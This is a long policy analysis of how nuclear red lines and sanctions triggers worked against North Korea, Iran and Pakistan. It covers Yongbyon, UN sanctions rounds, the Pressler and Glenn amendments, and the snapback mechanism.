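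The bombing is only partly to blame for the loss. Iran had been restricting inspectors since 2021, and now refuses them entry. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board on 19 November that no technical obstacle prevented a return, and accused Tehran of "stonewalling". According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had said before the meeting that the agency would get no access until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. Iran also accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. The accusation has some basis, since the 2025 bombing began the day after the board's finding, though the finding did not authorise any attack.

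Trump's latest threats concern Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex about two kilometres south of Natanz that the United States did not strike in 2025. On 26 November 2026 he said it would be the target if the United States resumed bombing, and added that he had seen no real activity there, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026). Satellite images show more traffic around the site than ever before, but they cannot show whether it contains centrifuges. Iran says no nuclear work takes place there and has not answered the IAEA's requests to visit. CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported that Trump has also suggested Iran has until the new year to accept a peace deal. He has not said what Iran would have to do at Pickaxe Mountain to prompt an attack.

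## North Korea: how the available responses ran out

Unlike Iran, North Korea built nuclear bombs. It tested six of them between 2006 and 2017, and no government has attacked it. Yet the United States had drawn its line early, in November 1993, when President Clinton said on television that North Korea "cannot be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb". His successors said much the same. They never withdrew the demand, but they threatened to punish North Korea for acts that came later and later in the programme.

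### The fuel rods of 1994

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and first let IAEA inspectors check its nuclear material in 1992. Samples from Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, suggested that it had extracted more plutonium from reactor fuel than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two waste sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice just before it took effect. By the end of that year American intelligence agencies thought it more likely than not that North Korea had one or two bombs, so it may have crossed Clinton's line before he stated it.

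The reactor's fuel rods held the best evidence of how much plutonium North Korea had made earlier, and inspectors could have worked out the amount by measuring a few hundred selected rods as they came out. The United States warned that it would break off talks and go to the Security Council if North Korea unloaded the reactor without these measurements. In May 1994 North Korea crossed that line and began removing all 8,000 or so rods, which destroyed the evidence about its earlier crossing. Within weeks the IAEA told the Council that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history.

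The rods also contained enough plutonium for about five more bombs, if North Korea reprocessed them. William Perry, Clinton's defence secretary, now saw reprocessing as the line that mattered. The Pentagon drew up a plan to destroy the Yongbyon facilities from the air. Perry thought it would work without spreading much radioactivity, but he worried that a war might follow. Central Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, and North Korea had long-range guns and rocket launchers dug into the hills on its side. In May, military planners told Clinton that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first ninety days, not counting civilians.

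Nobody could be sure that North Korea would not answer a raid on a few buildings with a war, even one it would probably lose, and South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, opposed a strike that would put his capital at risk. In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Christopher Ford, who ran non-proliferation policy at the US State Department until January 2021, points out that North Korea had deterred an American invasion for decades by threatening Seoul with conventional, chemical and biological weapons. He uses this to dispute North Korea's claim that it needed the bomb for its defence. The same threat made force a very unattractive way to stop the bomb. Hezbollah's rockets gave Iran similar protection until 2024, but nobody had a way to remove the guns facing Seoul.

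Perry set the strike aside and recommended UN sanctions, along with more American troops in the South in case North Korea attacked. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. On 16 June, Clinton and his advisers were discussing the reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang, which he was visiting as a private citizen. Carter reported that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, was willing to freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay.

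In the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea shut its reactor, stopped building two larger ones, sealed the reprocessing plant and stored the rods under inspection. In return it was to receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and, eventually, two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. Inspectors would have to wait years to examine the waste sites. The threat of sanctions and preparations for war helped produce the freeze, so it was partly enforcement. But the United States also paid for the freeze, and the agreement left open whether North Korea already had a bomb.

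### The same rods in 2003

During the 1990s North Korea also obtained centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of secret enrichment work. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments the next month. In December North Korea broke the seals at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it completed its withdrawal from the treaty. Over the following months it reprocessed the rods.

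In 1994 the United States had been preparing for war partly to prevent reprocessing, but in 2003 it set no deadline and announced no penalty for it. President George W. Bush said in May that he would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea, but he did not say what he would do. American forces had just invaded Iraq and would have struggled to fight a second war. American officials also believed that North Korea already had a bomb or two. At the end of 2002 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, asked on television what North Korea would do with two or three more while its people were starving. On that view the extra plutonium made an existing problem worse, whereas in 1994 it had looked like the start of one.

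The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003. According to Ford, China kept the Council from acting until North Korea's first nuclear test, more than three years later. Governments have never agreed on whether North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At treaty conferences, officials kept its name plate behind the chairman's desk to avoid taking a position on whether it was still a member.

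Several governments tried to raise the penalty for the next country to leave the treaty. South Korea and the United States wanted every state to end nuclear cooperation with a country that withdrew. Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left, proposed that the Security Council declare in advance that such a withdrawal was a threat to peace. Ford finds only one result, a non-binding resolution of 2009 that encouraged suppliers to ask for their goods back. He blames China and Russia, but also governments that think the treaty already favours the nuclear powers and don't want to be locked into it. He also sees a problem in principle with punishing withdrawal, because the treaty lets members leave if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests, and a small democracy facing conquest might have a good reason to do so.

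### Six tests, eight rounds of sanctions

On 3 October 2006, North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear weapon. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, said the country could have a future or these weapons, but not both. North Korea set off its first device six days later, with a yield below one kiloton. Within hours, Bush warned that if North Korea transferred nuclear weapons or material to others, the United States would consider it a "grave threat" and hold North Korea fully accountable. He also condemned the test, but his more specific warning was about something North Korea had not yet done with its bombs.

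A similar sequence followed in 2009. On 5 April, hours after North Korea launched a long-range rocket, President Obama said in Prague that violations must be punished. The Security Council criticised the launch, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, who had returned in 2007 under a later deal. It tested a second device on 25 May. In November 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, about 2,000 centrifuges in a hall at Yongbyon. The centrifuges gave North Korea a second route to a bomb, but the Council imposed no new round of sanctions over them.

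In January 2013, after another rocket launch, the Council promised "significant action" if North Korea launched or tested again. North Korea tested its third nuclear device three weeks later. Kim Jong Un, who had succeeded his father in 2011, then announced that he would build up the economy and the nuclear arsenal together. After two more nuclear tests in 2016, the red line moved to missiles that could reach American cities. In January 2017 Kim said he was close to testing one, and Donald Trump, then president-elect, replied on Twitter, "It won't happen!" North Korea fired two intercontinental missiles that July. In August Trump promised "fire and fury" if it kept threatening the United States. North Korea then threatened to fire missiles towards the American island of Guam, and on 3 September it tested its sixth and largest nuclear device, with a yield well over 100 kilotons. In November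 it tested a third intercontinental missile, with a longer range than the first two.

Trump considered military options, and the United States sent bombers and aircraft carriers to the region. The penalties that the outside world actually imposed were mostly economic:

| Security Council resolution | What came before it | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | First test | Heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, luxury goods |
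| June 2009 | Second test | Nearly all arms exports; searches of suspect cargo |
| March 2013 | Third test | Limits on banking and transfers of cash |
| March 2016 | Fourth test and a rocket launch | Coal and iron exports, with a wide exemption |
| November 2016 | Fifth test | A ceiling on coal exports; a ban on some metals |
| August 2017 | Two intercontinental missiles | A full ban on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports |
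| September 2017 | Sixth test | Textile exports; a ceiling on refined petroleum imports |
| December 2017 | Third intercontinental missile | A much lower petroleum ceiling; the return of workers from abroad |

The early rounds of sanctions took away little that North Korea, already isolated, needed. The Security Council didn't begin to restrict the country's main sources of export income until 2016, ten years after the first test, and it banned coal exports completely in August 2017. North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than four fifths in 2018. But Kim had already declared his nuclear force complete in November 2017. The heaviest sanctions therefore came when he had the least need for another test, and when giving in would have meant surrendering finished weapons.

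The Security Council added penalties gradually, which let North Korea adapt between rounds and come to expect that the next one would be bearable too. By the last rounds there was little left to threaten, as with Iran. The main options left in 2018 were cutting off China's supply of crude oil to North Korea and imposing American penalties on the large Chinese banks that handled North Korean business. Either could have hurt North Korea badly, but the first needed China's consent and the second would have started a financial fight with China.

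### What China and Russia wanted more

China accounted for more than nine tenths of North Korea's trade by the 2010s, so no economic penalty could work without China's cooperation. China did not want North Korea to have nuclear weapons, but it wanted even less for the state to collapse, which could send refugees over the border and put an American ally, with American troops, on the other side. Chinese diplomats therefore accepted sanctions after each test but argued for exemptions, and Chinese officials enforced the sanctions unevenly.

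Ford takes a harsher view, arguing that China and Russia do not mind nuclear proliferation as long as it threatens the United States and its allies and not them. His evidence includes Chinese help for Pakistan's bomb in the 1980s and China's efforts to shield North Korea from UN investigations of its sanctions evasion. But China voted for every round of sanctions in the table, including the ones that cut deeply into its own trade. Those votes are hard to reconcile with indifference, and fit better with a government that disliked the weapons but would not risk the North Korean regime's survival to remove them.

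Russia also voted for the sanctions through 2017, but in 2022 it joined China in vetoing a new round, and in 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the existing ones. By then it was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, and North Korean troops later joined the fighting. The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, reported in the spring of 2026 that Russia was giving technical help in return. John Parachini of RAND told the site that he was sure North Korea had received something for its "weaponry and blood". No source outside the two governments can say how much of the help concerns nuclear weapons. Russia is now North Korea's ally, and another round of sanctions is unlikely while that lasts.

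### From stopping a bomb to stopping its use

The official aim has changed very little. In March 2026 the United States, Japan and South Korea told the IAEA's board that they were committed to "complete denuclearization" (Japan's mission in Vienna, *Trilateral Statement*, 2026). Victor Cha, a former American negotiator quoted by The Cipher Brief, says officials have long told North Korea that everything is possible with denuclearisation and nothing is possible without it.

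An aim is not a red line, though, and the acts that might prompt the United States to use force have changed. In 1994 American officials planned a strike to prevent reprocessing. In 2006 Bush warned North Korea against transferring nuclear weapons or material. After the sixth test the defence secretary, James Mattis, promised "a massive military response" to any threat against the United States or its allies. By 2022 the official statement of American nuclear policy said that a nuclear attack by North Korea would mean the end of its regime.

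The line against transfer fared badly. In September 2007, less than a year after Bush's warning, Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Syria that the United States later said North Korea had helped to build. The help had begun years before the warning, which mentioned weapons and material but not reactors. Even so, it was the kind of export the warning was meant to stop. The Bush administration wanted to save its talks with North Korea, and in October 2008 it took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

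North Korea has never crossed the line against using nuclear weapons, and the threat behind that line is much easier to believe. Everybody would know if North Korea fired a nuclear weapon, and an American president would have strong reason to respond. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States again promised to defend South Korea with its full capabilities, "including nuclear". Shifting the threat from possession to use was probably sensible, because a threat to attack over bombs that already existed had become less and less believable. But the new threat applies only to an attack, so North Korea can keep adding weapons without triggering it.

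### Did the deals slow the programme?

On a less gloomy reading of the record, American policy failed to prevent the bomb but kept the arsenal smaller for longer. The best evidence for this is the freeze of 1994 to 2002, because inspectors at Yongbyon could see that the reactor and the reprocessing plant were idle.

In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that the small reactor, once restarted, would make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year. At that rate, it would have made almost 50 kilograms during the eight-year freeze, and the stored rods held another 25 to 30. At 5 or 6 kilograms a bomb, the freeze kept North Korea from obtaining enough plutonium for roughly a dozen weapons. The CIA's yearly figure is plausible because the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) put the yield of one recent reprocessing campaign,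 from the same ageing reactor, at 4 to 6 kilograms.

The CIA estimated that the two larger reactors would together have made about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for some fifty bombs. That is almost as many weapons as most outside analysts think North Korea has now. North Korea left the reactors unfinished during the freeze, and they decayed until it gave them up. But the country had lost its Soviet aid and was suffering a famine in the mid-1990s, so it might not have finished them without a deal either. The dozen bombs are therefore a safer measure of what the freeze achieved than the hundreds that the larger reactors could have made.

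The freeze was also incomplete in Altman and Miller's sense. It covered the plutonium route that inspectors knew about, while North Korea worked on enrichment elsewhere. People who agree on these facts still disagree about the US response. Critics of the Bush administration say it gave up a working control on plutonium because of a centrifuge programme that was years from producing anything. Its defenders reply that the United States could not keep sending oil to a government that was breaking its promises, an argument Iklé would have sympathized with. Both points are fair, but the timing counts against the decision to stop the oil, because North Korea reprocessed its rods within months of the freeze's collapse and did not show anyone a centrifuge hall until 2010.

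Later deals achieved less. In 2005 North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons, and in 2007 it shut the Yongbyon reactor again and then blew up its cooling tower. The talks broke down over verification at the end of 2008. Trump met Kim three times in 2018 and 2019. Kim suspended nuclear tests and intercontinental missile launches in 2018, but the Hanoi summit the following February ended without an agreement, and the missile launches resumed in 2022. Experts The Cipher Brief consulted call such gains "temporary at best". The 1994 freeze was temporary too, but it lasted eight years, which is a long time in a weapons programme.

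The case that sanctions slowed North Korea is weaker. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that North Korea had 30 warheads in 2023 and 60 in January 2026, according to the newspaper Dong-A Ilbo (2026). The estimate doubled while the harshest sanctions were formally in force, but enforcement had deteriorated by then. The programme might have grown even faster with unrestricted trade, but nobody has been able to isolate the effect of the sanctions.

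### The position at the end of 2026

Estimates of the arsenal differ by a factor of two. The Federation of American Scientists put it at about 60 warheads in March 2026. SIPRI gives the same figure, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the relevant chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, draws on more detailed estimates that the same two researchers publish with the federation. They work mainly from the forces a country has been seen to build and the fissile material it is thought to have made.

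CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026) reports that South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told lawmakers in August that the North was generally believed to have 80 to 120 warheads. Trump had said 57 the day before, and in April Grossi had spoken of "a few dozen" (Euronews, 2026). Some of the gap may come from counting different things. SIPRI thinks North Korea has assembled only 60 warheads but has enough material for 90, which is within Ahn's range. The rest comes from uncertainty about uranium. Analysts can roughly follow the plutonium because a running reactor gives off visible heat and steam, but centrifuges can work in an ordinary-looking building, and no inspector has been inside one in North Korea since 2009.

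North Korea is adding more enrichment buildings. It started one at Yongbyon in December 2024, and satellite images studied by CSIS, a Washington research institute, showed the exterior largely complete by June 2025. A year later state media published photographs of Kim walking between rows of centrifuges in a new plant. He said the country's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. Relying on the photographs that North Korea chose to release, the IAEA compared them with satellite images and concluded in August that they showed the Yongbyon building. The building could hold up to 28 cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026).

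VERTIC, a British organisation that specialises in verification, has estimated that the new plant, Yongbyon and a site at Kangson near Pyongyang could together make about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its planning figure for one bomb, so that would be enough for thirteen or fourteen bombs a year. This is an estimate of capacity, and nobody outside North Korea knows how many of the centrifuges are running.

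Grossi told the IAEA's board on 18 November that North Korea had also put up an extension to its original Yongbyon enrichment plant between mid-September and late October (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026). On 3 December satellite images showed the start of another large project beside the main reactor (Zwirko, *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*, 2026). Its purpose is not yet clear, though Kim had just called for more "nuclear materials".

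North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution in 2023, and Kim has now set a red line of his own. During a visit to a nuclear facility in late November, he called the country's nuclear status "absolutely inviolable" and said he would regard any challenge to it as "an open declaration of war", according to Anews' *North Korea's Kim calls for further expansion of nuclear programme* (2026). So far, he hasn't treated verbal challenges as declarations of war. When the IAEA's member states passed a resolution in September expressing growing concern about his programme, his sister, Kim Yo Jong, replied by calling those who hoped for denuclearisation "idiots".

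Kim also said that he was not seeking "recognition" from anyone (Zwirko, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone*). Many experts think he does want other governments to accept North Korea as a nuclear state, so that he can demand an end to UN sanctions (The Straits Times, 2026, *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility*). His conditions for talks suggest the same, since he has asked the United States to drop its "hostile policy" and respect North Korea's nuclear status. The war in Iran has made him less likely to give up his weapons. In the first weeks of the war, he said that events had proved North Korea right to keep them.

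Trump had repeatedly offered to meet Kim and offered again on his way to Asia in November. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the president was ready to begin a new dialogue, and the State Department had said it was open to talks without preconditions. Kim did not answer. The Standard's *Why Kim didn't meet Trump, despite the hype* (2026) reported that state media showed him at a ski resort, on a sacred mountain and at a naval university. Two weeks earlier, his sister had said there was no need to sit down with such hostile people, though she also listed dialogue among the country's options, according to Excélsior's *Trump aplaza una vez más su cita con Kim Jong Un*. Trump said on the flight home that the meeting would happen "at some point".

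It is unclear what Trump and Kim would negotiate. A few weeks before the trip, the United States, South Korea and Japan had reaffirmed the goal of complete denuclearisation. But Trump has called North Korea "sort of a nuclear power", and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has urged him to proceed in phases that end with denuclearisation. Some South Korean experts fear that talks would turn to arms control, and that the United States would ease sanctions while the North kept the short-range missiles that threaten the South, according to Park's *Trump floats Kim summit in China* (2026). Trump's joint declaration with the Chinese and Russian presidents, whom he met in Shenzhen that week, did not mention North Korea, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to meet North Korea's Kim Jong-Un 'at some point'*.

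## Triggers written into laws and agreements, and who could block them

After each North Korean test, governments had to agree on a penalty, and China had a large say in it. Legislators and diplomats have sometimes tried to avoid that argument by settling the response beforehand, in a law or a Security Council resolution. How well this works depends largely on what happens if nobody acts after a red line is crossed. Some texts impose the penalty unless somebody stops it, while others require a new decision to impose it, as Resolution 2118 did for Syria.

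| Trigger | Condition | If nobody acted | Who could change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressler Amendment, 1985 | Pakistan has a nuclear explosive device | American aid to Pakistan stopped | The president, by certifying that Pakistan had no device |
| Glenn Amendment, 1977 and 1994 | The president determines that a state without recognised nuclear status has set off a device | Sanctions began and had no end date | Congress, by passing a new law |
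| Resolution 2397, 2017 | North Korea tests another nuclear device or long-range missile | Petroleum limits stayed as they were | The Security Council, by passing a resolution |
| Snapback in Resolution 2231, 2015 | A party to the Iran deal reports a serious breach | UN sanctions returned after 30 days | The Security Council, by passing a resolution |

A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto, so a single veto was enough to block new sanctions on North Korea. Under the Iran deal, once a party reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

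### Pakistan's 5 percent limit and the yearly certificate

Pakistan had already set off one American trigger before Reagan took office. The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred most aid to countries that traded in enrichment equipment outside international inspection. President Carter applied it to Pakistan in 1979 because of a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta (Hathaway 2000, *Confrontation and Retreat*). After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan to pass weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration got Congress to set the amendment aside for Pakistan for five years.

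After that, the limits depended mainly on what Reagan told Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. In December 1982 Reagan warned him that the United States would have to end military aid if Pakistan assembled or tested a nuclear device, passed on the technology for one, broke international safeguards or reprocessed fuel without inspection. He did not include enriching uranium to high levels, so Pakistan could make bomb material at Kahuta without crossing any of these lines.

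In the summer of 1984, Zia told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich beyond 5 percent. Officials in Washington wanted the promise in writing, with a penalty attached, but disagreed about how plainly to state the penalty. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes the drafts. The Pentagon wanted to warn of the "gravest impact" on relations. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to say that aid would end. He argued that vaguer words might lead Zia to expect aid to continue even if Pakistan began stockpiling bombs.

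In a letter of 12 September 1984, Reagan told Zia that enrichment above 5 percent "would have the same significance" as the acts they had discussed in 1982, and the same implications for the two countries' security relationship. Zia could work out what this meant, but the letter did not mention ending aid, and the talking points that officials drafted for the ambassador did not mention penalties. Zia replied in November that Pakistan had no intention of making a nuclear device, and ignored the 5 percent limit.

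Pakistan broke the promise within two years. In *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency memo to the national security adviser, Adelman reported that American officials had confronted Zia that April with evidence of highly enriched uranium. Zia denied it, and Pakistan went on producing the uranium. Adelman, the official who most wanted to enforce the limit, complained that the United States had done nothing but "jawbone". He wanted Reagan to halt military sales during a review, and predicted that Zia would "blink". But his proposal was close to a bluff. He assumed that the United States would not want to end aid, because of Afghanistan, and admitted that it might have to back down if Zia refused.

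Meanwhile, Congress had created its own trigger in the Pressler Amendment, adopted in 1985. Most aid to Pakistan would stop unless the president certified every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. This looked strict because the cut-off was the default and the president had to sign a factual claim to prevent it. But the condition concerned possession, a much later stage than enrichment, and "possess" needed a definition. According to Adelman's memo, the government had taken it to include having all the parts and being able to assemble them quickly. Under that definition, he did not see how his agency could justify another certificate.

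Reagan certified anyway, and kept doing so for the rest of his term. The events of 1987 show how much evidence could accumulate without stopping certification. In July, American agents arrested a Pakistani national, Arshed Pervez, who was trying to buy a special steel for centrifuges. In August, Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that American information pointed to enrichment above 90 percent at Kahuta. Zia laughed this off and said that the American government "will have to accept my word". On 17 December, a jury convicted Pervez, and Reagan told Congress the same day that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device.

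Another law, the Solarz Amendment, required the United States to cut off aid to a government that tried to obtain bomb-making goods from it illegally. In January 1988 Reagan accepted that the amendment applied to the Pervez case and waived it in the same decision. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) documents the State Department's reasoning that a quarrel with Pakistan would weaken Reagan in his talks with the Soviet Union about Afghanistan. James Leach, a Republican congressman, had predicted the waiver, saying the amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that "a national security waiver is virtually inevitable".

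The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. That October, President George H. W. Bush signed the certificate once more, in a single sentence that repeated the wording of the law (Bush (1989), in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*). Officials later said they had known by then that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines. In October 1990 Bush did not certify, and the aid stopped.

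The usual explanation is that the United States no longer needed Pakistan, and the timing largely supports it. But Bush had signed the certificate once after the Soviet withdrawal, and Pakistan seems to have gone further in 1990, when by several accounts it shaped uranium metal into bomb cores during a crisis with India. The certificate had become less useful to the United States and harder to defend, and nobody can say which change mattered more.

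The cut-off froze 570 million dollars, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported, and stopped the delivery of 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered, but Pakistan didn't give up its bomb. Officials also began to narrow the ban. In July 1992 a State Department lawyer defended to the Senate the department's view that the law allowed commercial arms sales (Matheson (1992), in *State Dept. Legal Adviser Explains Pressler Amendment*). Congress exempted most economic aid in 1995, and President George W. Bush waived what remained in September 2001. The ban had lasted almost eleven years, roughly twice as long as the period when presidents certified that it should not apply.

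### The sanctions of May 1998

Senator John Glenn's amendment gave the president much less discretion. Congress passed the original version in 1977 and a stricter one in 1994. If the president determines that a "non-nuclear-weapon state" has detonated a nuclear device, he must impose sanctions "forthwith". The law treats only countries that exploded a device before 1967 as nuclear powers, so India, which tested one in 1974, counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The president may delay the sanctions once, for up to thirty days of a congressional session. He can waive them only if Congress passes a resolution allowing it.

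The sanctions required the United States to end most aid, arms sales, military financing and government credit. It also had to oppose loans from international lenders, stop American banks from lending to the government concerned and block some exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, the law did not explain how the sanctions would end, so lifting them would apparently take a new act of Congress.

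India announced nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Clinton signed the determination on 13 May. Pakistan announced its own tests on 28 May, and he signed another on 30 May. He did not use the permitted delay in either case. He responded this quickly partly because both governments had announced the tests themselves, so the evidence was not in dispute.

The speed of the sanctions on India did not stop Pakistan from testing. Pakistan had just watched the United States carry out its threat, so it had every reason to expect sanctions too. Clinton also telephoned Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, several times and offered help if he held back. Pakistan tested anyway because its leaders thought that leaving India's tests unanswered would be worse. Iklé's cheater, who expects to withstand the reaction, can likewise be sure that it will come. Still, the tests that took place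 don't show how many others the law may have prevented. India prepared a test in 1995 and called it off after American officials confronted it with satellite images, and the prospect of sanctions was probably among its reasons.

Congress began to retreat within two months. Pakistan, the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat, was about to hold an auction in mid-July, and American farmers could not take part without export financing. The Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm credits for a year, and the exemption became law on 14 July, a day before bidding closed. Hathaway found almost no mention of nuclear proliferation in the House debate. Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator from Kentucky, complained that stopping the sales would not affect dinner tables in Islamabad but would hurt Topeka.

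That autumn, Congress let the president waive most of the economic sanctions for a year, and Clinton did so in December. In October 1999 Congress gave him indefinite authority to waive them all, including the older ones under the Pressler and Symington amendments. Both houses passed the bill in the two days after the Pakistani army overthrew the elected government, and only one member spoke up about the coup. Hathaway concluded that Pakistan was now better placed under American non-proliferation law than at any time since 1990. Pakistan's tests of six nuclear devices had led to this change, but American farmers, business interest in India and a large group of pro-India members of the House contributed at least as much.

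Officials had also found gentler ways to apply the sanctions while they were in force. Government agencies honoured commitments made before the tests. The law required the United States to oppose international loans, but in July 1998 the administration decided that abstaining from an International Monetary Fund vote on Pakistan would be enough. No other country copied the American controls on exports with both civilian and military uses, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). American exports to India fell only from $3.6 billion to $3.5 billion in 1998 and were growing again the following year.

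After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan again. On 22 September Bush waived the remaining sanctions under the amendment. The sanctions had formally lasted forty months, but the main economic ones had lasted about seven.

By September 1998 Glenn had agreed that his amendment was obsolete, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Seeks Flexibility in Imposing Sanctions*. It failed partly because Congress, which had required the president to act, could still change the law, and its members answered to the wheat farmers. Schelling also thought every threat needed a promise, but the amendment did not specify what India or Pakistan had to do to get the sanctions lifted. Clinton's negotiators tried to supply terms, such as signing the treaty that bans nuclear tests, but India never signed.

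A penalty with no built-in way to end it can also obstruct a later settlement. When North Korea agreed to disable its reactor, American officials could not freely pay for the work because the same amendment applied. Congress passed a special waiver in June 2008 to allow the payments. The waivers for India and Pakistan, under a 1999 law recorded in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*, end if the country concerned explodes another device. Neither has done so since 1998, though by then both had learned much of what they wanted from testing.

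### The petroleum clause and the veto of May 2022

The Security Council adopted Resolution 2397 unanimously on 22 December 2017, after North Korea's third intercontinental missile test. The resolution limited crude oil deliveries to 4 million barrels a year and refined petroleum to 500,000. Earlier resolutions had threatened only "further significant measures" after another test. In Resolution 2397, the Council decided that it "will take action to restrict further" petroleum exports to North Korea if the country tested another nuclear device or a missile of intercontinental range.

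That was more exact than most of the threats against North Korea. It covered missiles that contributed to developing an intercontinental one, which closed an obvious gap, and it specified which goods the Council would restrict, but not how much the limits would fall or when. Above all, the Council had only promised to act, which meant passing another resolution, and no rule could compel a member to vote for it.

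On 24 March 2022, North Korea launched an intercontinental missile for the first time since 2017. The United States proposed lowering the annual limits on North Korea's oil imports to 3 million barrels of crude and 375,000 of refined petroleum. On 26 May, thirteen Security Council members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the resolution. Both had voted in 2017 for the promise to tighten the limits after such a launch. This was the Council's first public split over imposing sanctions on North Korea since they began in 2006.

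Russia argued that more sanctions would hurt ordinary North Koreans and achieve nothing. China said that the United States should offer relief and resume talks. They had some support in the text, because in the paragraph that promised the petroleum cut, the Council also said it was ready to suspend or lift sanctions in response to North Korea's conduct. In 2019, during Kim's pause in long-range tests, China and Russia had proposed easing some sanctions, without success. But the pause had ended by the vote, and the promise made no exception for members that opposed the penalty. Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months earlier was also an obvious explanation for its veto, and had little to do with North Korea.

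China and Russia faced few consequences for the veto. A month earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted a rule that it would debate every veto, so Chinese and Russian diplomats had to defend theirs there on 8 June. North Korea has launched several more intercontinental missiles since then, and the Council has not lowered the petroleum limits.

The 2017 sanctions also included an automatic step. A UN committee counts the refined petroleum that countries report delivering to North Korea, and once the total nears the yearly limit, its secretary must tell every country to stop deliveries. In July 2018 the United States said North Korea had already passed the limit by transferring fuel between ships at sea, and asked the committee to order a stop. Russia and China held up the request by asking for more evidence, and did the same in 2019. Stopping deliveries did not require a Council vote, but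 the committee works by consensus, and its official count includes only the deliveries that governments report, which leaves out smuggled fuel.

### Snapback

In 2015 the United States and its European allies were willing to lift the UN sanctions on Iran, but feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring them back, so the negotiators reversed the question the Council would vote on. Under Resolution 2231, any state in the deal could notify the Council of something that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into force.

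The snapback mechanism removed two of the obstacles that had held up other responses. Governments did not have to agree that Iran had committed a breach, because one participant's belief was enough, or agree on a penalty, because the old resolutions already contained it. Britain, France or the United States could start the process and then veto any attempt to stop it. The mechanism would expire on 18 October 2025.

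In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the snapback clause to restore UN sanctions on Iran. The Trump administration argued that the country was still a participant because Resolution 2231 listed it as one. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected, and the Council's president declined to put the matter to a vote. In September the United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government treated them as in force. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The clause allowed sanctions to return without a vote, but restoring them in practice depended on other governments accepting that the country invoking it had the right to do so.

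Britain, France and Germany clearly had the right to trigger snapback, but they waited six years after Iran's first breaches to use it. Snapback could be used only once, and it would end the deal they were trying to save. In January 2020 Iran's foreign minister also threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if they took the matter to the Security Council. The mechanism had no step between a diplomatic protest and the return of every UN sanction, so it was poorly suited to a country that was expanding its nuclear programme gradually.

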